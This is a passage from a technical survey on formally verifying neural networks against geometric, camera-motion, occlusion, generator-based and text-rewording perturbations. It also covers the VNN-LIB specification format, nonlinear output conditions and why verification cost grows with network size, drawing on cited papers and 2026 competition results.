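In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit two lines on each side of the curve instead of one. VENUS, a complete ReLU verifier, then checks the network together with these bounds. On 50 handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, the second line raised the share of images proved robust from 20 to 48 percent for rotations of up to 10°, and from 0 to 10 percent for enlargements of up to 1.3 times. Each proof covered the whole range in one call to VENUS. The advantage mostly disappears when the range is already split into narrow parts. On a CIFAR-10 test that combined a 2° rotation with a 2 percent shear and split the range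 into four parts, DeepG had proved 54.2 percent. VENUS proved 65.0 percent with single lines and 66.0 percent with double lines, so most of the improvement came from the better verifier.

Cohen and colleagues took the opposite route and made each part cheap. Their program, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table compares the methods on rotations of up to 30° in either direction, using 100 MNIST digits, of which the network classifies 98 correctly. (The times come from different machines, and Batten and colleagues describe their ten parts as 3° wide, which would cover only half this range.)

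| Method | Parts | Digits proved | Seconds per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 10 | 86 | 48 |
| DeepG | 60 | 98 | 211 |
| Batten and colleagues | 10 | 91 | 28 |
| Super-DeepG | 10 | 86 | 0.13 |
| Super-DeepG | 60 | 98 | 0.40 |

When the perturbation range is split into sixty parts, Super-DeepG verifies every digit that can be proven robust, taking less than half a second per digit. Splitting the range finely matters more here than choosing better linear bounds.

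The results are weaker on harder images. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG verified 65 of the 74 images that the network classified correctly. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, it verified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°. The TinyImageNet network had no special training against rotation.

Splitting can't always make up for loose bounds. FGV, a very fast program, bounds each operation in the rotation separately and uses plain intervals. On the same CIFAR-10 test, it reached 23 percent with parts 0.00002° wide. Parts a tenth as wide gave the same result and took 443 seconds per image. Parts that narrow are close to the resolution of 32-bit numbers, so rounding may explain the lack of improvement.

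### Camera motion

When a camera turns sideways, the picture shifts and also changes perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method of Batten and colleagues to such changes. A homography is the formula that relates two views of the same flat surface. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ and its focal length is f pixels. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the new picture, then shows the point

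( f(f sin ψ + u cos ψ)/D, f v/D ), with D = f cos ψ − u sin ψ,

of the old one. The division by D produces the perspective. This formula holds for any scene, because the camera only turns. If the camera also changes position, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and the method works only for flat scenes such as road signs, runway markings or a tabletop.

Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three datasets, treating each picture as a flat sign. GTSRB is the German traffic-sign dataset. The table gives the percentage proved:

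| Motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift along x, 0 to 1 metre | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Shift along y, 0 to 1 metre | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Shift along z, 0 to 1 metre | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture, pitch tilts the camera up or down, and yaw turns it sideways. Verification rates fall quickly as the range grows. On MNIST, the rate for yaw was 76 percent at 1°, 57 percent at 3°, and zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible and had not been trained for robustness. They could verify only 16 percent of its test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1 percent for turns of 1°.

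The yearly competition has its own camera benchmark, MetaRoom, with much smaller motions. Ladner and colleagues describe two kinds of specification, one in which the camera moves up to about 0.00001 metres along one axis and one in which it turns up to about 0.00025° around another. The networks have four or six layers and sort 32-by-56-pixel pictures of indoor objects into 20 classes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a third program, Bright, each solved 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6.

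These high scores come from the tiny radii. With a radius of a hundredth of a millimetre, it would take 10,000 ranges to cover a shift of 10 centimetres in either direction. The proposers rendered the pictures from a dense cloud of measured 3D points, recorded a lower and an upper value for each pixel, and gave the verifiers only the resulting box, without the camera motion. A box suits this renderer because each pixel shows the nearest point of the cloud, so its value can jump when another point becomes nearest, and a sloping line follows a jump poorly. The proofs apply to the real motion only if the recorded values are valid bounds for every camera position in the range.

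### What completeness requires

A verifier that is complete for ReLU networks is not necessarily complete for rotations or camera motion. VENUS checks the relaxed set, in which each pixel may lie anywhere between its bounding lines, so a counterexample it reports may be an image that no rotation can produce.

Batten and colleagues' results show this happening. For one range of shears on a two-layer network, VENUS proved 20 percent of the images safe using single lines and found counterexamples for the other 80 percent. With double lines, the shares were 26 and 74 percent. If both runs used the same 50 digits, VENUS found "counterexamples" for at least three digits that it later proved safe, so those counterexamples lay outside the true set. VENUS never timed out on MNIST, so it found a counterexample for every image it didn't prove safe, but some may be artefacts of the bounds. The same caution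 applies to the six counterexamples in MetaRoom, and it weakens Durand and colleagues' conclusion that networks are highly vulnerable to camera motion.

A verifier can check such a case by rotating the original image by exactly the counterexample's angle and running the network on the result. If the network still answers correctly, the verifier has to split the range and try again. For this process to end, the pixel bounds must close in on the true curve as the parts get narrower. Super-DeepG's bounds do this because it cuts each part into a fixed number N of pieces, so the safety correction on a part of width w is at most Lw/2N. Durand and colleagues' program, however, lowers or raises every line by at least a fixed tolerance. They set it to 0.01, which leaves every pixel a slack of more than two brightness levels out of 255, even on the narrowest part. A verifier that splits indefinitely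 with this program would also have to reduce the tolerance.

If the bounds converge and the property holds with a positive margin, splitting the parameters eventually finishes, for the reason given earlier for smooth networks. If the margin is zero, the splitting may never finish, even for a network with only ReLUs, because rotation makes the pixel values curved functions of the angle.

In principle, an exact answer is always possible for a ReLU network under rotation. With s = tan(θ/2),

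cos θ = (1 − s²)/(1 + s²) and sin θ = 2s/(1 + s²).

In each cell of the pixel grid, the brightness is then a ratio of polynomials in s. The claim that some angle in the range gives h ≤ 0 becomes a statement about real numbers that uses only arithmetic. Tarski's algorithm can decide this statement, at least when both ends of the range are whole numbers of degrees, but it is far too slow for any sizable network, so practical programs bound the curves instead.

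### Several parameters at once

As with pixels, each further parameter multiplies the number of parts. Super-DeepG used 60 parts for rotations of up to 30° and 100 parts for shifts of up to one pixel in both directions. Combining the two would take 6,000 parts, and adding scaling, split into 20 parts, would take 120,000. At the speed of the MNIST rotation test, about 0.007 seconds per part, one digit would then take about 13 minutes. Camera motion has six parameters, three for rotation and three for position. With 100 parts for each, there would be a trillion parts, and one digit would take about 200 years. Splitting only where a bound fails would reduce these numbers.

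Objects that move separately in a scene also add parameters. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) studies networks that control a machine using images of it. One of the machines, Acrobot, has two linked arms. The first arm rotates by θ₁ about a fixed point. The second rotates by θ₂ about the end of the first, which is at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first arm. No single rotation of the whole image describes this motion.

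Their program gives each arm its own image and a mask, α, which is 1 where the arm covers the background and 0 elsewhere. Pasting one object onto a background gives

pixel = (1 − α) × background + α × object.

DeepG computes linear bounds on the moving mask and the moving object, and linear bound propagation bounds the products. The program then carries these bounds through the control network and the equations of motion to get a box that contains every state the machine can reach at the next time step. The following step starts from this box.

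Estornell and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, using six-layer control networks. They report boxes that bound the reachable states over several steps, rather than the share of cases proved. For colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the picture took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The boxes loosened with each step, and on Acrobot they loosened fastest at the highest resolution. The image bounds or the controllers may explain that difference, since each resolution had its own network. The method needs an exact description of how the machine's state determines the picture, which a simulator provides but a real camera usually doesn't.

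With six camera parameters, researchers may settle for a weaker guarantee. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers a network that turns camera images into robot movements. The camera may rotate by up to 1° about each of three axes and shift by up to 1 millimetre along each of three axes. The method samples camera positions at random and derives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, instead of dividing the whole six-dimensional range into parts.

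### Occlusion and patches

When a set of perturbations is finite, a program can try every member. Mohapatra and colleagues do this for shifts by whole pixels and for occlusion, in which a square of fixed colour covers part of the image. A 28-by-28 image has 7,714 such squares, counting every size and position. Running the network on the image with each square applied either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. On average, their digit networks kept the right answer for squares up to about 11 pixels wide, and their CIFAR-10 networks did so up to about 3 pixels. Every test took less than 1.4 seconds per image.

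Running the network on every case gives complete verification without any bounds, and it works for every activation function. Network size affects only the time each run takes. A 224-by-224 photograph has about 3.8 million possible occluding squares, which is feasible to check even for a large classifier. Combining occlusion with shifts multiplies the number of cases, and adding a continuous change such as rotation makes it infinite again.

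In a patch attack, the attacker also chooses what the square shows. There are still finitely many positions, and each gives a box in which the pixels under the patch can take any value and all other pixels stay fixed. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that verifiers can take such sets directly as linear constraints on the pixels, whereas geometric changes first need an approximation like DeepG's. A 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 784 possible positions, with 75 free values at each. For a ReLU network, a complete verifier can settle each position separately. Each problem can still be hard because the free pixels vary over their whole range instead of a few brightness levels, which can make many more neurons unstable.

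## Verifying against learned image changes and rewordings of text

No formula describes how snow covers a road sign, how the sign wears over the years, or how people reword a question. But a verifier can only prove things about an exactly defined set of inputs. For images, researchers train a second neural network to produce the altered versions. For text, they list possible rewordings or draw a box around them. Current verifiers solve nearly all the competition problems of this kind, largely because only a few numbers vary in each. A proof about the network can't establish whether the set matches real snow or real speech.

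### A generator as the specification

A generator is a network G(x, z) that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and returns an altered version of x. In a generator for snow, different codes give different amounts and patterns of snow. If z ranges over a small ball Z, the perturbation set is

{ G(x, z) : z in Z },

and the verifier has to prove that h(G(x, z)) > 0 for every z in Z. This is the same form as for rotations, with a trained network in place of the formula. Because G is a network too, a program can join it to the classifier and verify the two as one network in which only z varies.

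Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained such generators on pairs of images, one clean and one altered. An encoder network compresses each pair into eight numbers, and the generator learns to rebuild the altered image from the clean one and these numbers. Another network receives only the clean image and predicts which codes are typical for it, as a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each number. (The whole design is a conditional variational autoencoder.) To verify the classifier on an image x, they allow all the codes

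μ(x) + σ(x)z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ,

so δ measures how many standard deviations a code may lie from the mean.

Earlier work on verifying generators assumed piecewise-linear activations, but most image generators end in a layer of sigmoids or tanhs, which keeps every pixel within the valid range. This puts 784 smooth neurons in front of an MNIST classifier and 3,072 in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A ReLU verifier can bound each sigmoid between two lines and then split ReLUs, but once it has split every ReLU, it has no way to tighten the bounds. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in the 2021 competition, where α,β-CROWN left 6 of 35 sigmoid problems unsolved without reaching the time limit on any of them.

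They designed Marabou's counterexample-guided refinement, described earlier, for this problem. Marabou keeps the ReLUs exact, splitting them where necessary, and over-approximates only the sigmoids. After each false counterexample, it adds tighter bounds to sigmoids whose outputs do not match the true curve. It adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles this limit in each later round.

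Each new bound consists of two straight pieces that meet on the curve. In the earlier example, the false counterexample gave a sigmoid the output 0.8 instead of 0.731 at the input 1. If the sigmoid's inputs range from −3 to 3, no single line through (1, 0.731) stays above the whole curve. A line that bends at that point, with a slope of 0.17 on the left and 0.20 on the right, does stay above it and excludes the false point. Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces are always enough. However, the solver may have to treat the two sides of a bend as separate cases, as it does for a ReLU. When the researchers gave every sigmoid two or three pieces from the start, the program could prove only smaller perturbation sets.

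For each of 100 images, they raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the program failed to settle the question within 20 minutes. They did this for ten combinations of generator and classifier. Refinement increased the average proved δ by about 5 to 13 percent over splitting ReLUs alone. In one MNIST test, linear bounds without any search reached 0.104, splitting ReLUs raised this to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157. As with the vision Transformers, most of the gain came from splitting ReLUs.

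The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the full method proved safe for fixed values of δ:

| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (MNIST) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation (MNIST) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The rows are not directly comparable because each generator has its own scale for codes. The classifiers were also very small, and the one for digits had hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

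Wu and colleagues also compared ways of training a digit classifier to withstand shear. Two methods that did not use the expected change reached almost the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7 and 79.5 percent. Yet at δ = 0.1 the program proved 37.0 percent of the tested images safe for one and 73.8 percent for the other. Accuracy on generated images was therefore a poor guide to how many images the program could prove safe, although some of the unproved images may also be safe. A method that trained on the expected change did best, with 96.5 percent accuracy and 86.6 percent of images proved safe.

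### The gap between the generator and the world

These proofs cover only the images that the generator produces from the allowed codes. That set may leave out some real photographs of a snowy sign and include images that no camera would take.

The sets in these experiments are also small. A random code has about an 8 percent chance of lying within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean in any one of its eight numbers, and about a two in a billion chance of doing so in all eight. Shear has only one parameter, so perhaps only one of the eight numbers matters much, but even then the set covers just 8 percent of the generator's usual range. Covering half of all random codes would require a δ of about 1.7, but the program could not prove any image safe against learned shear even at δ = 0.5.

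Wu and colleagues rely on a theorem that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proved in 2020. If the generator's training error is low enough, then with high probability it can produce an image within a distance β of a real altered image, using a code within a distance α of the mean. The theorem leaves three gaps. The α it needs may be larger than the δ in the verification proof, the difference of up to β may change the classifier's answer, and because the theorem holds only with high probability, there may be rare images that the generator cannot produce.

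The verifier can close the second gap by allowing every image G(x, z) + e, where e is any change of size at most β. This combines the generator with a norm ball, so a proof covers every real image within β of the generated set. But all the pixels then vary again, so the problem no longer has the small number of inputs that made it manageable.

Researchers can measure how closely the generator matches real changes by using photographs kept out of training. For each altered photograph, a program searches for the allowed code whose output comes closest and records the remaining distance. If 300 randomly chosen photographs all come within β, then at least 99 percent of photographs from the same source do so, with 95 percent confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The search may miss the best code, but this can only make the recorded distance too large. The result is a statistical estimate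 and may not hold for a different camera or an unusual snowfall.

Wu and colleagues' own tests used ordinary dataset images with fog, shear and blur applied by software, so formulas for these changes already existed. This makes the changes convenient for measuring the gap, but the tests give little evidence of how well a generator would capture real weather, such as snow on a street.

Specifications that don't use generators can have this gap too. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that they would ideally verify a network on all "reasonable" inputs. They found that set hard to define even for handwritten digits, so they used norm balls around test images instead. Wu and colleagues argue that a mismatch between specification and reality is common in formal verification and often unavoidable. They add that failed proofs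 can be useful, because a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier failed on a plausible image or the generator produced an implausible one and needs more training data.

The more serious objection is that a successful proof offers no such image to inspect. A generator that ignored its code would produce only one image, so proofs against it would be trivial. A high rate of proofs may therefore reflect a robust classifier or a generator with too little variety. Wu and colleagues want people to check the generated changes as well as the counterexamples. That would catch an obviously poor generator, but researchers who claim certified accuracy should also report the share of real photographs that the set covers.

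### Rewordings of text

For text, the simplest perturbation set comes from a list of acceptable replacements for each word. This set is finite, so running the network on every version of a sentence shows whether any replacement changes the prediction. A sentence of 10 words with four alternatives for each has 5¹⁰ versions, or about 9.8 million. With 20 words, there are about 95 trillion.

A verifier can avoid running the network on every reworded sentence by bounding many sentences at once. Language networks represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so the verifier can draw a box around the vectors of a word's alternatives and compute bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits one word's set of alternatives in two and bounds each part separately. This search always ends, even for smooth activations and a margin of zero, because repeated splitting eventually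 leaves single sentences, on which the verifier can run the network. Research groups led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang published early work on proving robustness to word substitutions in 2019.

Word lists miss most of what people mean by paraphrase, such as changes in word order or completely different phrasing. They can also allow substitutions that change a sentence's meaning. For example, "spicy" can replace "hot" in a remark about soup but not in one about the weather.

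The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, uses boxes around whole sentences instead. It has two datasets, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical questions. For each sentence in the class of interest, its designers generated variants by changing letters and words and by using the language model Vicuna to reword the sentence. They embedded each variant with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and worked with embeddings of 30 numbers. The perturbation set is the smallest box containing all these embeddings. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in this box.

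Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and three rewordings landed at (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9). The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. Its corner (0.4, 0.9) takes its first number from the second rewording and its second from the third, and perhaps no sentence has that embedding. A fourth rewording at (0.45, 0.6) would fall outside the box.

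Both problems grow with the number of dimensions. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, and almost every point in it matches no sentence, because there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. A counterexample may not correspond to anything a person could type. The box can also miss paraphrases. After n rewordings, another from the same source has a 2/(n + 1) chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any one coordinate. If the coordinates varied independently, a 30-dimensional box built from 50 rewordings would miss about 70 percent of new ones. Correlated coordinates would reduce this figure, but rewordings from real users, who don't write like Vicuna, could raise it.

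The box is still useful because it can cover rewordings that nobody listed, while running the classifier on the listed variants would completely check only those variants. But a proof for the box doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, by far the larger of the two networks. The proof guarantees the classifier's answer for a new sentence only after someone has computed the sentence's embedding and found it inside the box.

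### Results in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included safeNLP, as well as a benchmark that Marabou's developers built with a generator for sheared digits and another that uses conditional GANs. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator together with a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. In the GAN benchmark, the generator produces the view from a car's camera with another vehicle at a requested distance, and the discriminator also estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about the distance in the same way.

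These are the best results that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shear on MNIST | 342,000 to 855,000 | 8 | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Conditional GANs | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| safeNLP | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both achieved all three results. (The organisers list 792 inputs for the shear networks, but 784 of these are evidently the pixels of the original digit, which stay fixed.) The shear benchmark no longer separates the leading programs, since six of them solved every instance. Even SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 61.

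On safeNLP, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs, so splitting helped only with the proofs. In 61 percent of the boxes, the classifiers got at least one point wrong, although their designers had trained them against attacks inside such boxes. The competition accepts any point in the box as a counterexample, even if it doesn't correspond to a real rewording, so this result doesn't show that 61 percent of the sentences have a rewording that fools the classifier.

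The small number of varying inputs explains much of this success. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for the GANs and 256 for the learned shear, compared with 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 picture whose pixels can all vary. For safeNLP it gives about a billion boxes, but those networks have only 128 hidden neurons, so a verifier can split on neurons instead. A generator that captured all the effects of weather on a street scene would probably need more inputs, and each added input could double the number of boxes.

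### Writing the property down

A verifier receives the network in one file, usually in ONNX format, and the specification in another. The competition's specification language is VNN-LIB. A version 1.0 file lists constraints on the inputs X₀, X₁, … and the outputs Y₀, Y₁, …, and the verifier searches for values that satisfy them all.

The constraints therefore have to describe a counterexample. To state that class 3 always scores highest, the user has to write that class 0, or class 1, or some other class scores at least as high as class 3. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises having to negate properties by hand. A mistake in the negation would lead the verifier to prove the wrong statement.

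Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list further shortcomings of version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so developers wrote programs that accepted incompatible variants of it. It had no way to specify whether the numbers were real numbers or, say, 32-bit approximations. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, which ruled out direct comparison between two runs. Checking that a network is monotonic, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output, requires such a comparison because a counterexample consists of two inputs.

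Benchmark designers worked around these limits by building the property into the network. LinearizeNN, a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, joins an image generator to the controller. The task is to prove that the output y stays close to a linear function of the input x. Its designers could not state this relation between input and output in the specification, so they added a connection that carries x past the network to the end. To prove that y is always within 0.1 of 2x + 1, for instance, one can add a final layer that computes

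y − 2x − 1

and require the result to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With only four inputs, this benchmark was easy, and nine programs solved all 60 instances. The power-flow benchmark uses the same trick for its sines and cosines, as mentioned earlier. For monotonicity, designers merged two copies of the network into one file.

The trick is logically sound, but it means the verifier checks a different file from the one the product runs. Roy and colleagues add that solvers cannot share bounds between copies that have been merged.

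Version 2.0 lets a specification declare several networks, name their inputs and outputs, specify number types, refer to hidden layers, and mark two networks as equal or as having the same structure. Roy and colleagues give every specification an exact mathematical meaning, which they formalised in the proof assistant Agda. ONNX has no formal definition and keeps changing, so they define the language in terms of an abstract description of a network format, which others can fill in for each ONNX version.

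All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions in 2026, and four in the extended track used only version 2.0. One of those four benchmarks tests monotonicity on ACAS Xu, a family of small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. All 50 of its instances have counterexamples, and four programs found one for every instance. Another apparently involves pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its instances and found counterexamples for the other 4.

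Ladner and colleagues say that version 2.0 supports nonlinear operations. Its grammar includes addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are enough to express any polynomial, but not exponentials, sines or division. The designers of the power-flow benchmark would therefore still have to keep their trigonometric functions inside the network.

### Nonlinear output conditions

Most specifications compare outputs with each other or with fixed numbers, and these conditions are linear. Qin and colleagues studied three that are not.

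One concerns a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum with friction. Friction can only remove energy, so the predicted next state must never have more energy than the current one. With height h, angular velocity ω, mass m, length l and gravity g, the energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω².

The condition E(next) ≤ E(now) involves both the network's input and its output, and it contains a squared variable from each. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this condition directly.

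Another condition allows a classifier to confuse similar classes but not very different ones. Let d_j be the distance in meaning between class j and the true class, P_j the probability that the network gives to class j, and ε a limit. The condition is that the expected distance, the sum of all P_j d_j, is at most ε. The probabilities come from a softmax of the class scores y_j, so multiplying both sides by its denominator leaves

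Σ exp(y_j)(d_j − ε) ≤ 0.

The third condition limits the expected error when a program reads several handwritten digits and adds them up.

Such conditions affect completeness even if the network contains only ReLUs. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the energy condition leaves a quadratic problem instead of a linear program. This problem has one positive and one negative squared term, so it is generally not convex and can be much harder to solve exactly. The condition on class distances still contains exponentials, so deciding whether an expression is exactly zero remains difficult. The margin may also be zero by design, because a pendulum at rest neither gains nor loses energy.

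Qin and colleagues used an incomplete method that encloses the condition and the network in a convex relaxation and solves the resulting problem. To judge how much the method missed, they compared the share of test inputs for which they could prove the condition with the share on which an attack failed. For class distances on CIFAR-10, the two shares differed by less than 0.9 percentage points for pixel changes of up to 6/255. For sums of two digits, the difference was below 1.5 points at 2/255 but about 13 points at 6/255. They suspect that the products of probabilities in the digit-sum condition loosened the bounds.

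For the pendulum, which has only three inputs, they could compare their proofs with a search over 239,000 grid points. At a small perturbation radius, the search found no violation for 73.98 percent of the test inputs, and the relaxation proved 70.00 percent. (A grid search alone is not a proof, since a violation could lie between the points.)

They then compared two pendulum networks with similar test accuracy, one of which they had trained with a penalty for violating the energy condition. At a larger radius, they proved the condition for 64.16 percent of inputs for the network trained with the penalty and 34.53 percent for the other. When each network predicted 200 steps in a row from its own outputs, the network trained with the penalty followed the true motion closely and predicted that the pendulum would come to rest, while the other predicted that it would keep swinging.

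## Why the cost grows with network size

The generators and text classifiers in the previous section were manageable because few numbers varied or because the network was tiny. A classifier of full-size photographs has neither advantage if every pixel may change. Branch-and-bound search time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time per subproblem, and a larger network can raise both.

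### The number of subproblems

With k unstable neurons, the search tree can have up to 2^k leaves, each a subproblem to solve. For k = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion subproblems. At an assumed rate of 100,000 per second, a program would need about 127 days to solve them all. Ten more unstable neurons would multiply this time by 1,024, to about 357 years.

In practice, the number of subproblems a verifier processes per second varies widely. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports totals that imply about 25,000 per second for α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu networks and about 1.2 million per second on a set of neural controllers. Those networks are small, and each subproblem takes longer on a large image classifier.

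A search seldom visits every case, and the number it visits depends on how much each split raises the bound. Suppose the first bound is −1 and every split raises it by 0.1 in both branches. After ten splits, every branch reaches zero and the tree has 1,024 leaves. If every split raises the bound by only 0.05, the search needs twenty splits and the tree has about a million leaves. Halving the gain squares the number of leaves. Large networks tend to start with a bound further below zero and gain less from each split, because the error is spread over more neurons.

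### How looseness builds up with depth

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to bound a network. It gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value and computes the next layer's ranges from these alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show what goes wrong with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes

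y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,

which both range over [−2, 2]. The next layer adds them. The true sum is 2x₁, which also stays within [−2, 2], but the interval method returns [−4, 4] because it treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated. If every layer takes the sum and the difference in this way, the true ranges double every two layers and the intervals double every layer. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

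Linear bound propagation keeps the coefficients of x₁ and x₂, so the x₂ terms cancel and the bound is exact. In a ReLU network, its errors come only from unstable neurons. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each unstable neuron may add a constant to the bound. These constants add up over the layers.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that an early error also causes later ones. Suppose the input of a neuron actually ranges over [0.1, 0.9], so the neuron is always active. If loose bounds earlier in the network make the program compute [−0.4, 1.4], it has to treat the neuron as unstable, with a relaxation gap of 0.31 at zero. This gap adds error to every later layer, and the search may have to split the neuron even though it is always active.

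*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) measured interval ranges in a deep, narrow network and found that their widths grew exponentially with depth. Removing weights suppressed this growth. To save memory when computing linear bounds, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the inner ranges. This did not change the output bounds for a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, but it moved them by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The six-layer bounds were useless for comparing class scores.

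### What single-neuron relaxations cannot prove

Better lines around each neuron tighten the bounds only up to a point. Salman and colleagues measured the tightest bounds a program can get while enclosing each ReLU separately. They kept the full triangle around every unstable neuron and solved linear programs to find every neuron's range. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

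One of their networks was a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained adversarially against pixel changes of up to 0.1. The tightest bounds possible when treating each neuron separately proved 38 percent of the test images robust, compared with 29 percent for a fast approximation. An exact integer-programming solver, given an hour per image, proved 66 percent. Much of the gap between the fast approximation and the exact solver therefore came from treating neurons separately, a limit the researchers called the convex relaxation barrier.

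The larger of two numbers gives a small example. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

In the formula max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so its chord is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the chord equals 1/2, which makes the upper bound on the maximum 1.5 instead of 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation, so writing the function as a different network can't remove the error everywhere.

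An inequality that involves x₂ as well as the neuron does remove it. Since x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

and adding x₂ to both sides gives max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives inequalities of this kind by enclosing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it.

Even enclosing whole layers jointly leaves a limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, describe a network whose first layer maps a box of inputs to a set that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes

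|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is at least 1 on the true set and 0 at the midpoint. Any convex set that contains the two points must contain the midpoint too, so the relaxation cannot return a lower bound above 0. They prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, even for relaxations that cover any fixed share of the layers short of all of them, and that the same holds for sigmoid and tanh.

Splitting avoids this limit by dividing the set into convex pieces. In the worst case, a search using the tightest layer-wide relaxation finds the exact minimum with no more pieces than a search using single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes with exponentially fewer. However, bounding each piece takes much more computation.

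### Memory for the bounds

Before it can relax a network, a program needs a range for every neuron. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Each of its first two layers has 224 × 224 × 64 neurons, about 3.2 million. A matrix with one coefficient for every neuron and every input would take

3,211,264 × 150,528 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.9 terabytes,

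and the upper bounds need a second matrix of the same size. The largest graphics card available to competitors in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, had 24 gigabytes. A program can bound the neurons in groups, because each row of the matrix is independent, but this exchanges memory for time.

Most of the matrix is unnecessary in a convolutional layer, because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. VGG-16 uses 3 × 3 windows, so a neuron in its second layer depends on 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 inputs, and the coefficients for the whole layer fit in about 1 gigabyte. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier that computes which block of earlier neurons can influence each neuron and stores only their coefficients. This loses no precision, because all the other coefficients are zero.

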